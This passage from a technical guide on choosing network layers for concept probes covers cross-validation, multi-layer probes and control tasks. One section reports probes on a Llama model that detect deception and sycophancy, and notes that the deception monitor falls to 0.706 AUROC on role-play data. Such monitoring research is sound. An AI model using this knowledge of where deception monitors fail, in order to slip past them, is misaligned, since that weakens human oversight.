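A small leak remains in the last row of the table. The scores on folds 1 and 3 came from probes whose training images included fold 2, so fold 2 still had some influence on the choice of layer. Nested cross-validation removes this influence by running the whole selection inside each training set:

1. Set one outer fold aside.
2. Divide the remaining images into inner folds, and run an ordinary cross-validated sweep on them to choose a layer.
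3. Train a new probe at that layer on all the remaining images.
4. Score it on the outer fold.
5. Repeat for every outer fold and average the scores.

In nested cross-validation, the images in an outer fold don't affect the training of the probe they test or the choice of its layer. With 16 layers, five outer folds and five inner folds, the procedure trains 400 probes to choose the layers and five more to score them, compared with 80 for an ordinary five-fold sweep. Different outer folds may lead to different layers, so the average score measures the whole procedure, including the choice of layer. To get a single probe for use, the experimenter runs the inner sweep once more on all the images. When labels are plentiful, a separate test set can also keep the test images out of both training and layer choice, with far less computation.

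In *Character Information in Language Models*, Acharya, Rimal and colleagues (2026) measured how much the choice of layer inflates scores. They trained linear probes to predict properties of a word's spelling, such as its last letter, from the activations of 16 language models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. For each of 11 tasks, they used 800 examples, 12 evenly spaced layers and three folds, keeping all examples of a given word in the same fold. They mainly used the method in the last row of the table. Choosing the best layer on all the data instead raised accuracy by 0.1 to 1.9 percentage points, depending on the task. The increase did not grow with model depth, which is unsurprising because they probed 12 layers in every model.

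Acharya and colleagues note that their selection was not fully nested and that they ran no nested version, so these figures approximate the full bias. The figures are small partly because 800 examples give fairly precise scores. With 100 test images, as in the bird experiments, the standard error is almost three times as large, and the bias would grow roughly in proportion.

A sweep can choose a good layer even when it inflates that layer's score. When the layers are nearly equal, chance determines which one scores highest and inflates its score, but any of them would have worked. When one layer is much better than the rest, it usually scores highest for that reason, with little inflation. Someone who only wants a working probe can therefore run a plain sweep without worrying much about this bias. Reporting the probe's accuracy, or comparing it with a method that wasn't chosen as the best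 of 12 attempts, requires separate test data or nested cross-validation.

### One layer for each concept

To detect several concepts, one can choose a single layer for all of them or a separate layer for each. CME (Kazhdan et al., 2020) trains predictors for each concept on several layers and keeps the layer whose predictor has the lowest error. It uses the predicted concepts to predict the network's output, which gives a simpler model that imitates the network.

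The case for probing each concept at its own layer is strong when probe accuracy peaks at very different depths, as it did for threats in general and threats of checkmate in AlphaZero. If the concepts are similar, such as the colours of different parts of a bird, using one layer for all of them may reduce accuracy only slightly.

Choosing a layer separately for each concept is noisier, because each choice depends only on that concept's validation images. A shared choice for the 11 bird concepts could use 11 times as many scores. A sensible compromise is to find the best shared layer first, and to use a different layer for a concept only if its own validation scores are clearly better there.

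Averaging results over many concepts reduces noise but does not remove selection bias, because each concept's best score is too high on average. A CME-style selection therefore needs separate test data for every concept.

### The earliest of the best layers

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, used a rule that also settles ties. They took the earliest layer with the highest cross-validated AUROC. Their model was a Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters and 32 layers, and they probed it for three concepts:

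- **Deception.** The model reads the same true statement after an instruction to be honest or to be deceptive.
- **High stakes.** A user describes a situation in which a mistake could do serious harm.
- **Sycophancy.** An assistant agrees with a user's false claim instead of correcting it.

At every layer, they averaged the activations over the relevant tokens, used the difference of averages as the probe, and scored it with five-fold cross-validation. This probe needs no iterative training, so testing all 32 layers takes little compute. They then trained several kinds of probe at the chosen layer and tested them on data from other sources. The table shows the result for the best probe on each new dataset.

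| Concept | Chosen layer | Depth | AUROC in the sweep | AUROC on new data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Deception | 12 | 37.5% | 1.000 | 0.992 and 0.706 |
| High stakes | 20 | 62.5% | 0.949 | 0.774 |
| Sycophancy | 19 | 59.4% | 0.940 | 0.879 |

For deception, AUROC was at least 0.996 at every layer from 11 to 20. Layers 12 and 13 tied at 1.000, and the rule selected layer 12 because it breaks ties in favor of the earlier layer. This preference had almost no other effect, since it applies only when scores are identical. A more useful rule would take the earliest layer whose score is within one standard error of the best. Here it would probably choose layer 11 or 12, and on noisier curves it could move the probe several layers earlier.

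A near-perfect score in the sweep did not guarantee a good score on other datasets. The first new deception dataset resembled the training data because its honest and deceptive examples had the same replies and differed only in the surrounding instructions. In the second, the model played characters with a reason to lie, and the honest and deceptive replies differed. The best probe's score fell to 0.706 on the second dataset.

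A poor choice of layer may not be the main reason for this drop. Bajwa and Poesio report that Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model reached 0.964 on the same role-play data, so the size of the model could matter more. But the sweep could not have revealed a problem with the layer, because the training data were so easy that ten of the candidate layers could not be told apart. A harder validation set, or one from a different source, would make the comparison between layers more informative.

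The rule also tends to favour layers that suit the probe used in the sweep. Bajwa and Poesio chose the layer using the difference of averages and then trained logistic probes at the same layer, which they acknowledge mildly favours the difference of averages. That method is a reasonable way to narrow the range of layers, but it can be clearly less accurate than an optimised probe, as it was for the sex of animals. It therefore seems safer to make the final choice among the best few layers with the kind of probe one intends to use.

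### Scoring the layer instead of a probe

Some methods rank layers by a property of their activations. In *Concept Probing*, Ribeiro and colleagues propose a method for automatically choosing which layer to probe for a given concept, based on how informative the layer's representations are about the concept and how regular they are with respect to it. They validate it on several networks and datasets.

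There is a good theoretical reason to consider both how much information a layer holds about the concept and whether that information is arranged in a way the probe can use. Mutual information never increases with depth, so a method that maximised it alone would never rank any layer above the input. A sweep with ordinary probes measures both properties at once, since a probe fails if the information is missing or if its arrangement doesn't suit the probe.

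d'Aquin (2023), in *Finding Concept Representations in Neural Networks with Self-Organizing Maps*, measures the arrangement more directly. A self-organizing map is a grid of cells, trained so that similar activation vectors land in the same cell or in neighbouring ones. One trains a map on a layer's activations for the whole dataset and then looks at where the examples of a concept land. Among several measures, d'Aquin found relative entropy to be a suitable indicator of how well a layer represents a concept. If p(i) is the share of the concept's examples that land in cell i, and q(i) is the share of all examples that do, the relative entropy is

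D = Σ p(i) log₂ [p(i) / q(i)].

If the concept's examples are spread over the map like everything else, p and q are equal and D is zero. Photographs labelled "yellow belly" make up 14% of the bird collection. If they had a group of cells to themselves, D would be log₂(1/0.14), or about 2.8 bits.

One map per layer is enough for any number of concepts, and it can show that a concept forms two or three separate clusters. The measure still requires concept labels, and it may miss concepts that a linear probe can detect, because a map with a few hundred cells reflects the largest differences between examples. In a bird classifier, these may be differences between species or poses. If the layer encodes a belly colour in one minor direction, birds with that colour could be scattered across the whole grid.

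*Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025) proposes measures of representation quality that describe a language model's layers without reference to a particular concept. These measures could suggest a range of layers to probe before anyone labels data. But a layer's score is the same for every concept, so the measures can't show that one concept is easiest to read at a different layer from another (say, deception at layer 12 and sycophancy at layer 19).

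### A fixed depth

The method that takes the least work is to choose a depth before looking at any results. For example, Odonnat and colleagues propose probing language models at 60% depth. *What Does Animal Re-Identification Learn?* also uses a fixed layer, layer 9, for all its main analyses. This layer was chosen because changing its activations gave the best balance between a strong effect and little damage to performance, and because it is among the mid-to-late layers that other probing studies commonly found most informative.

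De Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues averaged their probes' accuracy over a few layers fixed in advance for each architecture, so that their findings about labels and data quality would not depend on one layer. This also avoids selection bias, because no layer is chosen for its score. The average understates the best layer's accuracy, so it is better suited to comparing probes or datasets than to building a detector.

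A fixed depth needs no labels for selection, and it can't overfit a small validation set. Its weakness is that the best depth varies with the concept and the network. In Bajwa and Poesio's single model, it ranged from 37.5 to 62.5%. Studies of larger Llama models, which they cite for comparison, chose much earlier depths for similar concepts:

| Concept | 8-billion model, 32 layers | 70-billion model, 80 layers |
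|---|---|---|
| Deception | layer 12, 37.5% | layer 22, 27.5% |
| High stakes | layer 20, 62.5% | layer 31, 38.8% |

The two high-stakes results used the same training data, but someone who copied the larger model's relative depth would have probed the smaller model at layer 12 instead of layer 20. Model size may not explain the whole difference, because the studies also used different probes and scores. One used logistic probes and accuracy, and the other used the difference of averages and AUROC. A depth copied from a published study was found using that study's probe and score, which is another reason to check it.

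A fixed depth is best used as a starting point. Testing three layers, such as those at 50%, 65% and 80% depth, would show whether probe performance is still rising or has begun to fall, and it leaves less room for selection bias than a full sweep.

### Geometric Evolution Maps

The methods so far look for the layer where a concept is easiest to separate. *Geometric Evolution Maps* (first version May 2026, revised in August) argues that this layer may be too early, because the direction that represents the concept is often still changing there. It takes a direction from a later point, where the change has slowed.

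The method builds on Henry (2026), in *The Concept Allocation Zone*. A concept allocation zone is a range of layers over which a concept becomes measurably separable. To find these zones, one passes matched pairs of sentences through the model, one sentence expressing the concept and the other not. At layer l, let μ₊ and μ₋ be the average activations for the two groups, and let Σ₊ and Σ₋ be their covariance matrices, which describe how the examples vary around those averages. The separation is

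S(l) = ‖μ₊ − μ₋‖ / √(½ (tr Σ₊ + tr Σ₋)),

where tr adds up the variances of all the units. It is the distance between the two averages relative to the typical spread within a group. The direction of the concept at that layer is μ₊ − μ₋, scaled to length 1.

Henry reports that, across 34 models and seven concepts, S(l) often has more than one peak when plotted against depth. The method divides this curve into zones at the low points between peaks. It reads the concept's direction at a zone's last layer, and the next layer is called the handoff layer.

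In a model with layers 0 to 31, for example, S(l) might peak at layers 10 and 24, with a low point at layer 16. The first zone would end at layer 16, and its handoff layer would be 17. The second zone would end at layer 31, which would also be its handoff layer because no layer follows it. Picking the layer with the highest S(l) would instead give layer 10 or 24.

The first version of *Geometric Evolution Maps* stated that a zone ends where the direction stops turning faster than a set threshold. The revision corrects this, stating that only the low points of the separation curve determine the boundary and that the amount of rotation does not affect which layer is chosen.

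The rotation is large. The revised study covers 17 concepts, such as sarcasm, urgency and negation, in each of 29 language models. The cosine between a concept's directions at the start and end of a zone averaged 0.285, where 1 means the directions coincide and 0 means they are perpendicular. Two estimates of the direction at a single layer, each from half of the sentence pairs, had an average cosine of 0.970 in seven models, so estimation error can't easily explain the low average across zones. However, that check used the layers with the clearest separation, and estimates at the start of a zone are probably noisier.

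If a concept's direction rotates between layers, a direction learned at one layer may not work at another. An ordinary probe reads the same layer it was trained on, so it can be accurate there even if the concept has a different direction two layers later. Choosing a later layer because the direction has settled there is therefore justified only if there is evidence that the later layer gives a better probe.

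The study tests this by removing the concept's direction from the activations, either at the handoff layers or at the peaks, and measuring how much separation remains at the model's final layer. It counts a direction as better if removing it leaves less separation. The handoff layers did better in 341 of the 493 combinations (69.2%), and in a majority of concepts for 21 of the 29 models. In an earlier subset of 23 models, removing the direction at the handoff layers eliminated on average about 8 percentage points more of the separation than removing it at the peaks.

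In a control experiment, depth largely explained this advantage. Handoff layers come after the peaks, and removing a direction close to the output leaves the model fewer layers in which to rebuild the concept. Handoff layers did better than other layers at a similar depth in only 263 of the 493 combinations (53.3%), which is no better than chance. The revision concludes that the benefit comes from using later layers, and that the handoff layer has no special advantage.

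The method has two further weaknesses as a way to choose where to attach a detector. Removing a direction tests how much of the final separation depends on it, not how accurately a probe detects the concept in new text. The method also doesn't yield a single layer. Concepts had 2.21 zones on average, and the last zone always runs to the end of the model, so 45% of handoff layers were the final layer, which is seldom the best place to probe a language model.

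The separation curve is still useful for finding candidates. If it has two distant peaks, a single sweep can pick either one by chance. Acharya and colleagues found this pattern when they asked models about a word's spelling. Probes at the answer position had a first rise at about 10% depth, similar in models of every size, and a second in the later layers that was much stronger in larger models. In small models, the selected layer was sometimes one of the first few. They recommend reporting results for separate ranges of layers, because a single best score can mix two different signals.

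### Labels, computation and new data

The next table compares the methods for one concept and 16 candidate layers, assuming the activations are already stored and cross-validation uses five folds.

| Method | Concept labels needed to choose | Calculations needed to choose | Use on new data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sweep with one validation set | Training and validation labels | 16 probes | Depends on how well the validation data match the new data |
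| Nested cross-validation | All labels, reused in turn | 400 probes, plus 5 to score the result | Same, with a fairer estimate on familiar data |
| Earliest best layer | All training labels | 80 differences of averages | AUROC between 0.71 and 0.99 on four datasets |
| Fixed depth | None | None | Not tuned to any one dataset, but ignores the concept |
| Geometric Evolution Maps | Matched pairs of examples | 16 differences of averages | Main tests removed directions instead of detecting concepts |

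A linear probe on 500 stored vectors of 2,048 numbers trains very quickly, so training even 400 of them is usually practical. The number of labels is the tighter limit. When there are only a few hundred, cross-validation is preferable to a separate validation set because it uses every image for both training and selection.

None of these methods protects against a change in the data by itself. Nested cross-validation gives a fair estimate of how a probe will perform on images like those in the sample, but not on blurred photographs if every labelled photograph is sharp. The data used for selection probably matter more than the selection rule. In Uselis and Oh's work on faces, using altered images only to select the layer gave a large gain over the last layer. If labelled examples from the intended setting are scarce, they may therefore be more useful for choosing the layer than as extra training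 data.

### When the choice matters little

Choosing the layer carefully is mostly unnecessary when a probe's scores barely change from layer to layer. Bajwa and Poesio's deception scores differed by no more than 0.004 across ten consecutive layers. Tikhomirova and Wulff's scores for properties of words also stayed nearly level over long runs of layers when they averaged over many sentences. In such cases, checking the labels or averaging over more tokens is likely to matter more than which selection method is used.

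The way to tell whether a curve is flat is to compare the layers image by image. Suppose that probes at two layers are right on 88 and 84 of the same 100 test images. If only the first is right on eight images and only the second on four, the difference is four percentage points with a standard error of about 3.4, which is not a good reason to prefer either layer. If the probes had disagreed on only four images, and the first had been right on all four, the standard error would be about 2 and the evidence for a real difference somewhat stronger.

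If probes on several layers are equally accurate, one on an earlier layer produces its output sooner, and one on a layer with fewer activations has fewer weights to estimate. If the probe will be used on unfamiliar data, the best way to choose between these layers is to test them on a few labelled examples of that data, because layers that do equally well on the original images may differ on the new ones.

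## Should a probe read one layer or several?

Most methods for choosing an attachment point, including the automatic one from Ribeiro and colleagues, select a single layer. A probe can instead take activations from several layers. The simplest way is to join the layers' activations into one long list and train an ordinary linear probe on it. Training then sets how much weight each layer gets.

### What several layers can add

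A concept may combine details that are easiest to read at different depths. For "yellow belly", an early layer may show the exact shade and a later layer may show which part of the picture is the belly, so a probe on both could do better than a probe on either. Likewise, in the two-bit network, a linear probe did better on the input and output together than on either alone. Reading several layers also avoids having to guess the right one in advance.

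*Vertical Fusion* (Di Salvo, Rai et al., 2026) trained a small nonlinear probe at each of the 12 layers of a vision transformer. Across 16 datasets, at least one probe at an earlier layer correctly classified between 18% (ImageNet) and 76% (handwritten digits) of the images that the last-layer probe got wrong. On a dataset of 200 bird species, the share was 37% of 659 mistakes.

These shares are upper limits, because choosing the right layer for each example requires already knowing the answer. They mean very little for a yes-or-no concept, because when the last-layer probe is wrong, any probe that disagrees with it is right, even one that guesses. The first-layer probe was right on 1,794 of the 4,202 images that the last-layer probe got wrong in the tissue dataset, the only one with two classes, compared with 4 of 659 in the bird dataset.

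A trained combination of layers closed 45% of the gap between the best single layer and a perfect choice of layer for each image. Di Salvo and colleagues think the layers help because they act as slightly different copies of one signal rather than as sources of independent information. Earlier layers corrected more mistakes on the datasets where the layers' wrong predictions were most similar.

### What several layers risk

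The main risk of reading several layers is overfitting. The pooled vectors from all 16 blocks of a ResNet50 contain 15,104 numbers, compared with 2,048 for the last block alone. When a probe has more inputs than training images, it can usually find weights that reproduce any labels on those images, including random ones. With 500 labelled photographs, this is already true of the last block, and using all 16 blocks gives the probe many more accidental patterns to fit.

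Reading extra layers doesn't always help in language models. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026), linear probes on all layers together scored close to linear probes on one layer at 80% depth. A nonlinear probe with 64 hidden units did worse with all layers than with one.

Reading many layers also makes it harder to tell where the useful information is. If a probe on 16 blocks detects yellow bellies, its success doesn't show which block made that possible. The probe's weights don't reliably show this either, because neighbouring layers carry much of the same information and training can divide the weight between them in many ways.

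### Input Reduce

De Sousa Ribeiro and Leite designed a search procedure, Input Reduce, to find a small set of units for the mapping networks they tested on the synthetic trains. It works backwards through the frozen network:

1. Start at the layer nearest the output, with an empty best set.
2. Form a candidate set from all the units of the current layer plus the best set so far.
3. Train a mapping network on the candidate set and measure its accuracy on validation images.
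4. If it is more accurate than the best so far, or equally accurate with fewer units, make the candidate set the new best set.
5. Rank the units by importance, drop the lowest 20% and return to step 3. Leave the layer after nine rounds in a row without an improvement.
6. Move one layer towards the input and return to step 2. Stop if the layer just searched brought no improvement.

A limit on the size of the best set keeps it from growing during the search. Getting from 10,000 units down to four takes about 35 rounds, so the procedure trains many probes, but each one is small. Each concept again had 800 training, 200 validation and 1,000 test images, so the search did not inflate the scores below.

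| Network | Concept | Accuracy, all dense-part units | Accuracy, Input Reduce | Units kept |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | Has a freight wagon | 93.7% | 92.6% | 453 |
| Type A | War train | 97.2% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Type A | Empty train | 99.4% | 99.4% | 2 |
| Type A | Has a reinforced car | 99.5% | 99.3% | 4 |
| Type B | Has a freight wagon | 96.8% | 96.3% | 2,374 |
| Type B | Passenger train | 94.9% | 94.3% | 1,107 |
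| Type B | Long train | 96.7% | 97.0% | 534 |
| Type B | Freight train | 95.2% | 94.9% | 1,247 |
| Type C | Has a freight wagon | 94.6% | 95.0% | 519 |
| Type C | Rural train | 98.2% | 99.2% | 7 |
| Type C | Mixed train | 94.8% | 97.5% | 14 |
| Type C | Has a long wagon | 98.1% | 98.1% | 12 |

The full sets had between 10,464 and 10,608 units, so the probes kept about 5% of them on average, with almost no change in average accuracy. The clearest gain was for war trains, which have both a reinforced car and a passenger car. Going from 10,480 units to four cut the error from 2.8% to 0.7%. A probe with four inputs is much less able to overfit 800 images.

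Probes kept 5% of the units on average, but about 13% on the type B network and about 1% on the other two. The ontology may explain some of this difference. Every war train or empty train is type A, and every rural or mixed train is type C, so a compact representation of these concepts near the output would be useful for those two networks. Freight wagons are less directly related to the final answer, and probes for them used hundreds of units in all three networks. But passenger trains don't fit this explanation, because every passenger train is type B and the probe still needed 1,107 units.

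### How the search can miss an early concept

The stopping rule saves time on the assumption that if one layer doesn't help, the layers before it won't either. Suppose a concept is readable only in the first two layers of a five-layer network. The search starts at layer 5 and always accepts some set of units there, because any accuracy beats the starting value of zero. Since the concept isn't readable at that layer, the validation scores scatter around 50% with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points, and the best of a few dozen attempts might reach 57% by chance.

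The concept still can't be read at layer 4, so the search gets past that layer only if another lucky score beats 57%. Otherwise it returns the useless units from layer 5 without trying layer 2, where a probe might have scored 95%. The search is more reliable when a concept fades gradually towards the output, because each earlier layer then improves on the last.

The search can also miss units that are useful only together, because once it discards a unit from a late layer, it never tests that unit with units from earlier layers. Searching every layer regardless of progress would fix the early stop, but it would require training more probes and still wouldn't retest discarded units.

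*Uncovering the Latent Potential of Deep Intermediate Representations* (Batra, Gumber and colleagues, 2026) presents LOES, a method that avoids the early stop in another way. LOES picks the best single layer first, then compares all the remaining layers in each round. Before scoring a layer, it subtracts whatever a linear function of the chosen layers can predict, so a layer gets credit only for what it adds. This resembles conditional probing. The score also rewards layers whose activations vary evenly in many directions, which makes linear probes more stable. LOES adds whole layers up to a fixed number, so its selection is easier to locate than scattered units but includes many activations that the probe may not need.

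### Smaller frozen networks

In 2025 experiments by de Sousa Ribeiro and colleagues, shrinking the frozen train networks hurt most probes but barely affected mapping networks, perhaps because mapping networks could read several layers. These experiments used Input Reduce with a simpler ranking, by the size of each unit's largest weight, and a lower patience setting for leaving a layer.

The way these networks were shrunk supports that idea but also limits it. Only the dense layers were resized and retrained, so a mapping network could still take its units from the convolutional layers, which were left unchanged. The experiment shows that having a choice of layers helps when some of them lose capacity, but it is weaker evidence about a network that is small throughout.

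The mapping networks' overall lead in the same study may also come partly from a good choice of layer, since the other probes' scores are averaged over several layers. A sweep over layers with a linear probe would give the same advantage.

### Head2Toe

The idea of selecting units from the whole network also worked on much larger image classifiers. Evci, Dumoulin and colleagues (2022), in *Head2Toe*, tested it on 19 image tasks with 1,000 labelled examples each, using a ResNet50 and a vision transformer that had learned to classify ImageNet. Their starting point was an argument about fine-tuning. Suppose that fine-tuning changes the weight between unit i and unit j by a small amount Δw_ij. The network's output F then changes by approximately

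Σ_i h_i Σ_j (∂F/∂z_j) Δw_ij,

where h_i is the activation of unit i and z_j is the total input to unit j. This is a weighted sum of activations from every layer, much like the output of a linear probe on all layers. The match is imperfect, because the inner sum can differ from image to image while a probe's weights stay fixed.

Head2Toe pools each layer's activations, scales them to the same overall size and joins them into one list, which can still have more than a million entries. It then trains a linear classifier on the whole list with a penalty on Σ_i s_i, where s_i is the square root of the sum of the squared weights from activation i to all the classes. The penalty pushes all the weights from an unhelpful activation towards zero together. (A probe for one yes-or-no concept has a single weight per activation, so s_i is the absolute value of that weight.) Finally, it keeps the activations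 with the largest s_i and trains a new classifier on them, using cross-validation to decide how many to keep.

| Average accuracy on 19 tasks | ResNet50 | Vision transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, last layer | 57.0% | 52.8% |
| Linear probe, all layers, standard penalty | 63.3% | 61.8% |
| Head2Toe | 65.8% | 63.3% |
| Fine-tuning | 63.6% | 63.2% |

Most of the gain came from including the other layers. With only a standard penalty on large weights, this gave 6.3 of the 8.8 points gained in the ResNet50 and 9.0 of the 10.5 in the transformer, and selection added the rest. Selecting individual activations worked better on average than selecting whole layers, and most tasks did best with activations selected for that task. This suggests that concept probes need a new selection for each concept.

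Head2Toe's gains were largest on tasks unlike ImageNet. With the ResNet50, accuracy on photographed house numbers rose from 47.5% to 84.1%. On pet breeds, which ImageNet covers well, it rose only from 87.4% to 87.6%, and on scene types it fell from 34.4% to 32.9%. Head2Toe matched fine-tuning on average, but at locating an object in synthetic images it reached 64.9%, compared with 94.8% for fine-tuning.

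### Attention over layers

A linear probe on several layers gives each activation the same weight for every image. In January 2026, Ciernik, Morik and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Final Layer*, proposed a probe whose weights can vary with the image. From each layer of a vision transformer it takes two vectors, the summary token and the average of the patch tokens, which makes 24 vectors for 12 layers. Learned matrices turn each vector into a key and a value. The probe compares every key with a learned query q and gives vector k the weight

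a_k = exp(q · key_k / √m) / Σ_j exp(q · key_j / √m),

where m is the length of a key. The weights add up to 1, and the output is the average of the values with these weights. The probe does this several times in parallel with different matrices, combines the results and passes them to a linear classifier.

Ciernik and colleagues tested nine frozen transformers on 20 datasets. The table gives the accuracy of a linear probe on the last layer's summary token, averaged over the nine models, and the change in percentage points for each of three other probes.

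| Dataset | Last layer, summary token | Last layer, attention over all tokens | All layers, linear | All layers, attention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 56.1% | +30.3 | +24.4 | +27.3 |
| Traffic signs | 71.5% | +18.0 | +8.8 | +13.5 |
| Simulated 3D scenes | 44.9% | +13.7 | +7.9 | +10.7 |
| Facial expressions | 59.1% | +7.7 | +6.3 | +10.1 |
| Diseased retinas | 45.8% | +1.9 | +5.9 | +6.9 |
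| Aircraft models | 55.7% | +9.3 | −1.6 | +6.4 |
| Tissue samples | 82.0% | +5.0 | +5.3 | +2.9 |
| Pets | 94.0% | −0.2 | −2.0 | +0.3 |
| Average of all 20 | 75.7% | +5.3 | +3.8 | +5.5 |

A probe that attends over all layers raised average accuracy on every dataset, by 5.54 points overall. The same kind of probe gained 1.8 points when it could use only the last layer's two vectors, so the earlier layers contributed about 3.7. The tasks that gained most depend on fine detail or use images unlike the pretraining data. The probe put most weight on the last layers for pets and everyday objects, and more on the middle layers for satellite images and facial expressions.

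But attention over all the tokens of the last layer alone gained nearly as much, 5.3 points. On house numbers, traffic signs and aircraft, it did better than attention over all layers. The last layer's patch tokens evidently still contained much of the information these tasks needed, which the summary token had left out. Earlier layers made more difference for retinas and facial expressions.

Joining the layers for a linear probe was less reliable, and lowered accuracy on four datasets, all with fewer than 80 training images per class. Attention can overfit too, and Ciernik and colleagues suspect that it did on the tissue samples. By their formulas, an attention probe for a model with 768 activations per token has about 4.7 million weights, while a linear yes-or-no probe on the same 24 vectors has 18,433. Most of their datasets had thousands of training images, so the results are weak evidence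 about probes for a concept with a few hundred labels.

### Fusing concept vectors

Using several layers raises a different problem when the aim is to measure how a concept affects the network's output. Kim and colleagues introduced a score for this, a share of images between 0 and 1. The score uses a separate concept vector at each layer, so scores from different layers can disagree. For example, "dotted" may seem to matter for zebras at one layer but not at the next.

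GCAV, from He, Sinha and colleagues (2025), in *GCAV*, sets out to remove this disagreement by building one shared vector per concept, in three stages:

1. **Compression.** A separate autoencoder for each layer turns its concept vectors into codes of a common length. An autoencoder is a network trained to compress its input and then reconstruct it.
2. **Alignment.** Another network learns to bring together the codes for one concept from different layers and to separate them from codes trained on random images.
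3. **Fusion.** An attention module combines a concept's aligned codes into one. Its training penalises differences between the scores at different layers, and also penalises moving too far from the original vectors.

The decoders then convert the shared code back into one vector per layer, and the score comes from these new vectors. The table gives results for zebras in GoogleNet, an older image classifier.

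| Concept | Original score, average | Original spread across layers | GCAV score, average | GCAV spread |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Striped | 0.783 | 0.185 | 0.699 | 0.042 |
| Zigzagged | 0.647 | 0.232 | 0.503 | 0.027 |
| Dotted | 0.463 | 0.218 | 0.373 | 0.019 |

The standard deviation of the scores across layers fell sharply, and "striped" kept the highest score. But training directly minimised this deviation, so a low value doesn't show that the new scores are more accurate. A vector that scored 0.5 at every layer for every concept would have a deviation of zero and be useless. A test with manipulated concept images is more informative. He et al. altered the "dotted" images to make the concept look important at one layer. The original score there rose from 0.52 to 0.96, while the GCAV score rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

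Some of the disagreement between layers may also be worth keeping, because it can show that a layer's vector matches the concept poorly, which averaging would hide. In *Probing the Probes* (2025), most layers gave similar results for the concept "dog", but several late layers did not show the expected high scores for dog breeds. The vectors at those layers probably did not match the concept well, even though the probes could separate the examples.

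*E-TCAV* (2026) measures the agreement between two layers by averaging 1 − |difference between their scores| over all concepts. If two layers score one concept 0.9 and 0.6 and another 0.5 and 0.4, their agreement is 1 − (0.3 + 0.1)/2 = 0.8. Low agreement is a reason to check the vectors at both layers. GCAV doesn't test whether a fused vector detects the concept better in new images, so someone building a detector has little reason to use it.

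### When one layer is enough

A single layer is usually enough when the concept is relevant to the network's task, the images resemble its training data and there are only a few hundred labels. All three conditions hold for "yellow belly" in the bird classifier, so a linear probe on one of the last blocks is the natural first choice. More layers are worth trying only if that probe doesn't perform well enough.

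It makes sense to try other attachment points and ways of pooling within one layer before adding more layers. Odonnat and colleagues found that in language models, always attaching the probe to the second normalisation at 60% depth recovered on average 86% of the gain from finding the best single attachment point. In image models, the best fixed choice recovered only 42%, so there is more reason to search. For a concept that depends on a small part of the picture, averaging over a few regions instead of the whole image may help more than adding another layer.

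Reading several layers is more promising when the images differ from the pretraining data, when the concept combines fine detail with an object or part, or when there are thousands of labels. The fair test compares the best single layer with that same layer plus one or two from other depths, on images not used to choose the layers. If the gain is within the noise, the single layer is preferable.

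Someone studying where a network represents a concept should train a separate probe at each layer, even if a combined probe is more accurate. Input Reduce can narrow the search to a few units, but it drops units that duplicate information from others. The four units it kept for war trains are therefore enough to detect the concept, but other units may encode it just as well.

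## Does the layer where a concept is easiest to read show where the network uses it?

The layer where a concept is easiest to read does not by itself show where the network uses it. A high probe score at a layer shows that a small classifier can predict the concept's labels from the activations there. The probe may have learned something that usually accompanies the concept, and the rest of the network may not use either one. Showing that the probe detects the concept and showing that the network uses it require separate evidence.

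| Claim | Evidence it needs |
|---|---|
| A probe can read the concept at this layer | Accuracy on new examples that is clearly better than guessing |
| The probe reads this concept and not a correlate | A control task, or examples in which the concept and its usual companions come apart |
| The network's output depends on the concept at this layer | A change to the concept in these activations that alters the output more than a random change of similar size |

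A yellow-belly probe near the bird classifier's output may be detecting the species instead of the belly. Even if the probe responds to the visible belly, the classifier may not use that information, because many birds can be identified by the head alone.

### Control tasks and selectivity

A probe can reach high accuracy by recognising individual items and memorising their labels. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how well probes can do this. They trained probes to predict a word's part of speech, from 45 possible tags, using activations from the language model ELMo. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same wherever the word occurred, so "dog" might have tag 17 in every sentence. Because these tags are random, a probe can predict them only by identifying the word from its activations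 and remembering its tag. They defined selectivity as the accuracy on the real tags minus the accuracy on the random ones.

| Probe | Where it reads | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | First layer | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Linear | Second layer | 96.6% | 65.2% | 31.4 |
| Nonlinear | First layer | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Nonlinear | Second layer | 97.0% | 88.2% | 8.8 |
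| Linear | Untrained network | 96.3% | 75.7% | 20.6 |

On the first layer, the nonlinear probe beat the linear one by 0.1 percentage points on the real tags, but it also got 92.8% of the random tags right. Because it can memorise so much, its accuracy gives little evidence about how ELMo organises words. Shrinking its hidden layer from 1,000 units to 10 cut its accuracy on the random tags to 80.6%, while its accuracy on the real tags was 97.2%. Dropout, a popular remedy for overfitting that switches off random units during training, did not reliably help.

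The linear probe was 0.6 points more accurate on the first layer but 5.4 points more selective on the second. Hewitt and Liang suggest that probes on the first layer rely more on the identity of the word, which is a strong clue to its part of speech. That is plausible, but the control score measures only how easily a probe could use word identity at each layer, not whether the probe trained on the real tags did so.

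*Probing via Prompting* (2022) objects to the use of control tasks. Its probing method scored 74.5% on the random tags, which would make it the least selective of the methods compared, although the paper's other tests pointed the opposite way. The paper attributes the conflict to the assumption that activations can't contain random labels, so any success on a control task must come from the probe. But if the tag depends only on the word and the activations identify the word, the activations already contain much of the information the control task requires.

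Suppose the control task for the bird classifier assigns each of the 200 species a random "yes" or "no". Activations near the output represent species very clearly, so a probe could predict these labels almost perfectly. Selectivity would be close to zero even if a probe could also easily read whether the belly is visible. A better control shuffles the real labels among photographs of the same species, so that recognising the species no longer helps to tell whether the belly is in view.

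*Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses a control of this kind. Its probes predict which internal states from a language model's written reasoning will succeed when copied into another run. States from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well just by detecting a state's position. To rule this out, the control shuffles the labels among states at the same position. All 50 probes in the main analysis still beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 AUROC in one model and 0.263 in the other.

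Control tasks don't always change a comparison between layers. *Refit the Probe* (2026) trained a control probe for each task, architecture and layer. All of them scored at chance, so selectivity ranks the layers exactly as accuracy does.

### Probes that learn a correlate

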